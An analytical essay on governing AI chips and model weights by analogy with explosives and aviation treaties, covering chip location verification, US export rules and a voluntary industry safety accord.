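| Does use consume it? | Yes | Yes | No, a chip works for years | No |
| Ease of copying | Needs an explosives factory | Needs a chemical plant | Needs some of the world's most advanced factories | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
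| Lawful demand | Armed forces, police, mining, construction | Farming and mining | Cloud computing, research, most large businesses | The same, plus private users |
| Detectability | Poor without a marker | Good in bulk, poor in small parcels | Good for large data centres, poor for loose chips | Very poor, since it is only a file |
| Existing stocks | Treaty deadlines of 3 and 15 years | Farmers use most of it within a season or so | Chips already sold keep working | Everyone who downloaded a published file may still have it |
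| Military exemption | Unmarked explosive may stay in weapons | Rarely matters | US export rules do not limit American forces | No treaty exists, and one file can serve both sides |
| Substitutes | Homemade mixtures | Other precursors | Older or foreign chips, rented access | Other published models |

Chips are more like plastic explosive than fertiliser. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares them with the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A rule on chips can therefore start at the factory, as the 1991 convention on marking explosives did. But chips, unlike explosives, are not used up when they are used. An owner can resell a chip, or rent it to someone abroad without moving it, so the rule has to keep applying to the chip for years after the sale.

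Few producers make model weights, as with chips, but this no longer limits supply once the weights leak, because anyone with a copy can supply others. Chips and weights therefore need separate rules, and the rules on weights need to take effect before anyone outside the company that developed them has a copy.

### How a location check works

The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and smugglers get round this by buying chips legally in a third country and re-exporting them. A location check is meant to reveal that a chip has moved. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, in which a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

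- **Formula:** maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2, because the signal travels both ways.
- **A quick reply:** a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip is within 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.
- **A slow reply:** an answer after 40 milliseconds allows any distance up to 6,000 km. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

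The check can therefore show that a chip has not been smuggled, but it cannot prove that one has. Satellite positioning would be a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and often do not get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

Transformer cites estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that the software update might cost less than $1 million. Both costs are small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of chips that smugglers reportedly move.

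A location check on a chip works very differently from a chemical marker in explosives. DMNB, the usual marker, evaporates whether or not the bomber cooperates, and a nearby detector picks up the vapor. A location check works only if the chip is switched on, connected and set to respond. Often the only warning sign is a missing response, which may just mean that the chip is broken or in storage.

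The marker also allows detection but not identification. Each chip's key is unique, which makes it closer to an identification taggant, and like a taggant it is of little use without records, in this case of where each chip ought to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing this, even when a chip changes hands several times. It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

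One shortcoming of location checks is that a smuggler who has the chip may be able to extract its key and put it in a device that answers from Malaysia. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences instead, a method that identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Inspectors could also check chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from IAPS, a policy institute that favours location checks, describes visits as effective but too expensive for routine use. It also warns that owners could stage or fake a video inspection.

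A more basic objection is that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, and better location pings would not solve the problem. It is a reason to add other checks while still looking for smuggled chips.

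### Checking what chips are used for

To learn what a chip is doing, inspectors need some form of reporting. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two: checking that the uses a company declares are what it says they are, and checking that there are no others. They describe six largely independent ways to do it:

- security features in the chip itself, which would record traces of its work for confidential analysis;
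- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with rerunning parts of the declared work;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

Suppose a data centre reports 90 units of computation, 60 for customers and 30 for training a model. If the power readings imply 110, the operator has to explain the other 20. An operator could still disguise one kind of work as another, and inspectors have to detect this without seeing trade secrets.

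Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until research has advanced. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are ready now, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. ICAO's explosives specialists were in a stronger position after Lockerbie because they could choose among known compounds.

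The methods also apply only to work that uses thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a ban on large training runs would encourage cheats to spread the work over many small sites, much as bombers switched ingredients to avoid controls. The same paper says export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections.

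### American law on chips in December 2026

The newest binding rule, which deals with rented access, took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it for public inspection. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers compute provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

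"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a large customer's work among small sites.

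The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the new use needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the user is American-owned.

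The rule depends on what exporters know, and a customer can hide its owners behind a shell company. In practice, the rule does not resolve the objection about the chip in Singapore unless someone can check who is using the machines.

Congress is considering location checks in the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that may become part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to show whether anyone had diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including pings and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could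 prepare for them.

The industry's response recalls the dispute over taggants. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. A trial on a few thousand exported chips would provide better evidence of feasibility than either statement.

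Nvidia has also argued publicly against "kill switches" that could disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill forbids them. However, the clause it quotes states only that the bill does not require them, which gives a foreign buyer less assurance than a ban would.

Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the measures on 3 December, but Congress had not yet passed them.

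### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers it in about 13 minutes. After publishing the file, a developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons.

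A deadline like the 1991 convention's would achieve little for published weights, because using them does not consume them and nobody can see who has kept a copy. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers query the model can still change or withdraw it.

Marks can help trace a model or its output. One method of marking text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model more likely to choose from one half. In 200 words by a writer who does not know the key, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

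That result suggests that the marked model wrote the text. It does not show who requested the text or whether the text is dangerous, and a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote something. The method is least useful where the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave out the software that adds the mark.

A developer can mark the weights themselves by giving each business partner a copy that answers a secret question differently. If a stolen model appears online, its answer shows whose copy leaked. Like an identification taggant, the mark leads investigators to the last lawful holder, who may not be the thief. Further training may erase the mark, and investigators cannot put the question to a model that its holder uses in private.

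Neither kind of mark makes model weights detectable at a checkpoint the way DMNB makes plastic explosives detectable. A border guard or network operator cannot tell an encrypted file of weights from any other encrypted file.

Controls on weights must therefore come before release, through tests and protection against theft. In 2024, Belfield cited a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and said that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers, before they deploy a model widely, to test how far it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction and to deal with any serious risk.

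The United States, by contrast, has loosened its export controls on model weights. A January 2025 rule created a category for certain model weights, but the government said that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category on 19 November 2026.

If model weights leak, controls on chips still have some effect, because serving a very large model to millions of people takes a great many chips, but a small group that needs only a few answers can manage with far fewer.

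### Proposals for an ICAO for AI

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international body that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether each government's rules for AI developers met a minimum standard. Certified countries could refuse AI products from uncertified ones and stop exporting specialised chips to them. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, calls the body the International AI Organization and limits it to civilian AI.

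The proposal borrows ICAO's method of auditing governments but adds a penalty that ICAO lacks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites ICAO as a model for monitoring, and mentions that some observers want to go further and inspect large data centres. In Belfield's version, which follows the nuclear system, an international agency would check national rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

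A milder feature is the duty to notify ICAO when national rules differ from a Standard. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes this duty as promising and credits the transparency it creates, rather than sanctions, with the near-universal adoption of ICAO's rules. For AI, I expect notification would be a poor substitute for verification.

 The country with the most capable developers could exempt itself with a letter, and its exemption would matter more than all the others' compliance.

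In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for rules closer to those of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The article adds that inspectors can examine an aircraft but can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

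Other researchers doubt that any existing institution is a good template. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the main objections to an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate: the technology moves faster than institutions, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The first two objections also apply to an AI version of ICAO. ICAO's rules on checked bags took decades to develop.

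*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO's combination of common standards, accident investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most useful as a model for reporting incidents. It cites a proposal to have an independent authority carry out investigations and to separate reports from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to hide failures. These measures are probably the easiest part of the aviation system to copy, because they do not require governments to agree on how dangerous AI is or to limit what anyone builds.

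### The White House accord and its auditors

The United States has so far relied on a voluntary agreement for the safety of the models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the Trump administration in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for parts of it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them:

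- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for internal controls. These should ensure, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027:** minimum standards for those controls are in place. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

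Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. A company that misses an accord deadline risks mainly embarrassment and the government's displeasure, while an exporter that breaks the remote-access rule risks legal penalties. The company also chooses its own auditor, unlike a state audited by ICAO.

Voluntary measures can still be useful. The accord set a deadline for auditors about three months after signing, faster than any aviation treaty. Like ICAO's limit on liquids, the accord could work without being binding if large customers or insurers refused to deal with a company without a satisfactory audit.

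### Rivalry between states

The most serious objection to using these precedents is that no country gained an advantage over its rivals by leaving explosives unmarked, whereas a country that delays training a powerful AI model may fall behind one that does not. Marked C-4 explodes just as well as unmarked C-4, so an army that obeyed the 1991 convention was at no disadvantage against one that cheated. Baker and colleagues make the risk of one-sided restraint central to their case for verification, and they report that lawmakers in both the United States and China have retreated from stricter rules for fear of falling behind.

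Governments reached agreement on plastic explosive even though their armies held large stocks of it. They exempted explosive already in weapons and allowed fifteen years to deal with the rest. An exemption for military AI might likewise make a treaty possible, but it would leave a larger gap, because a thief who copied a military model's weights could share them without limit, whereas explosive taken from a shell can be used only once. Soldiers and civilians also use the same chips and often the same models, so a state could move forbidden work into an exempt data centre.

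The 1973 hijacking agreement between the United States and Cuba is a better precedent for an AI agreement between rivals, because the two governments were enemies. But compliance was easy to see, since the US government knew within hours when a hijacked aircraft landed in Havana and could ask what had happened to the hijacker. A secret training run would produce no such visible event, so an AI agreement would need much more verification than either precedent had.

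The American chip rules aim to deny China something it wants, so they are not a bargain of this kind. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection to the measures in the defence bill. Belfield proposes offering access to chips in return for oversight, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries. An offer of access becomes less valuable to China as it makes better chips of its own.

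An agreement to protect weights from theft by terrorists, or to exchange warnings about attempted attacks, would require less of both sides. Like marking explosives, it would target outsiders and leave each government's own capabilities intact. A limit on how powerful a rival's models may become is closer to arms control, for which the aviation treaties are of little help as a precedent.

Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack could make governments more willing to cooperate, and they cite the rapid cooperation after September 11. The Security Council acted quickly then, but it ordered states to use powers they already had, such as freezing bank accounts. By contrast, inspectors cannot yet install tamper-proof monitoring devices because nobody has finished designing them.
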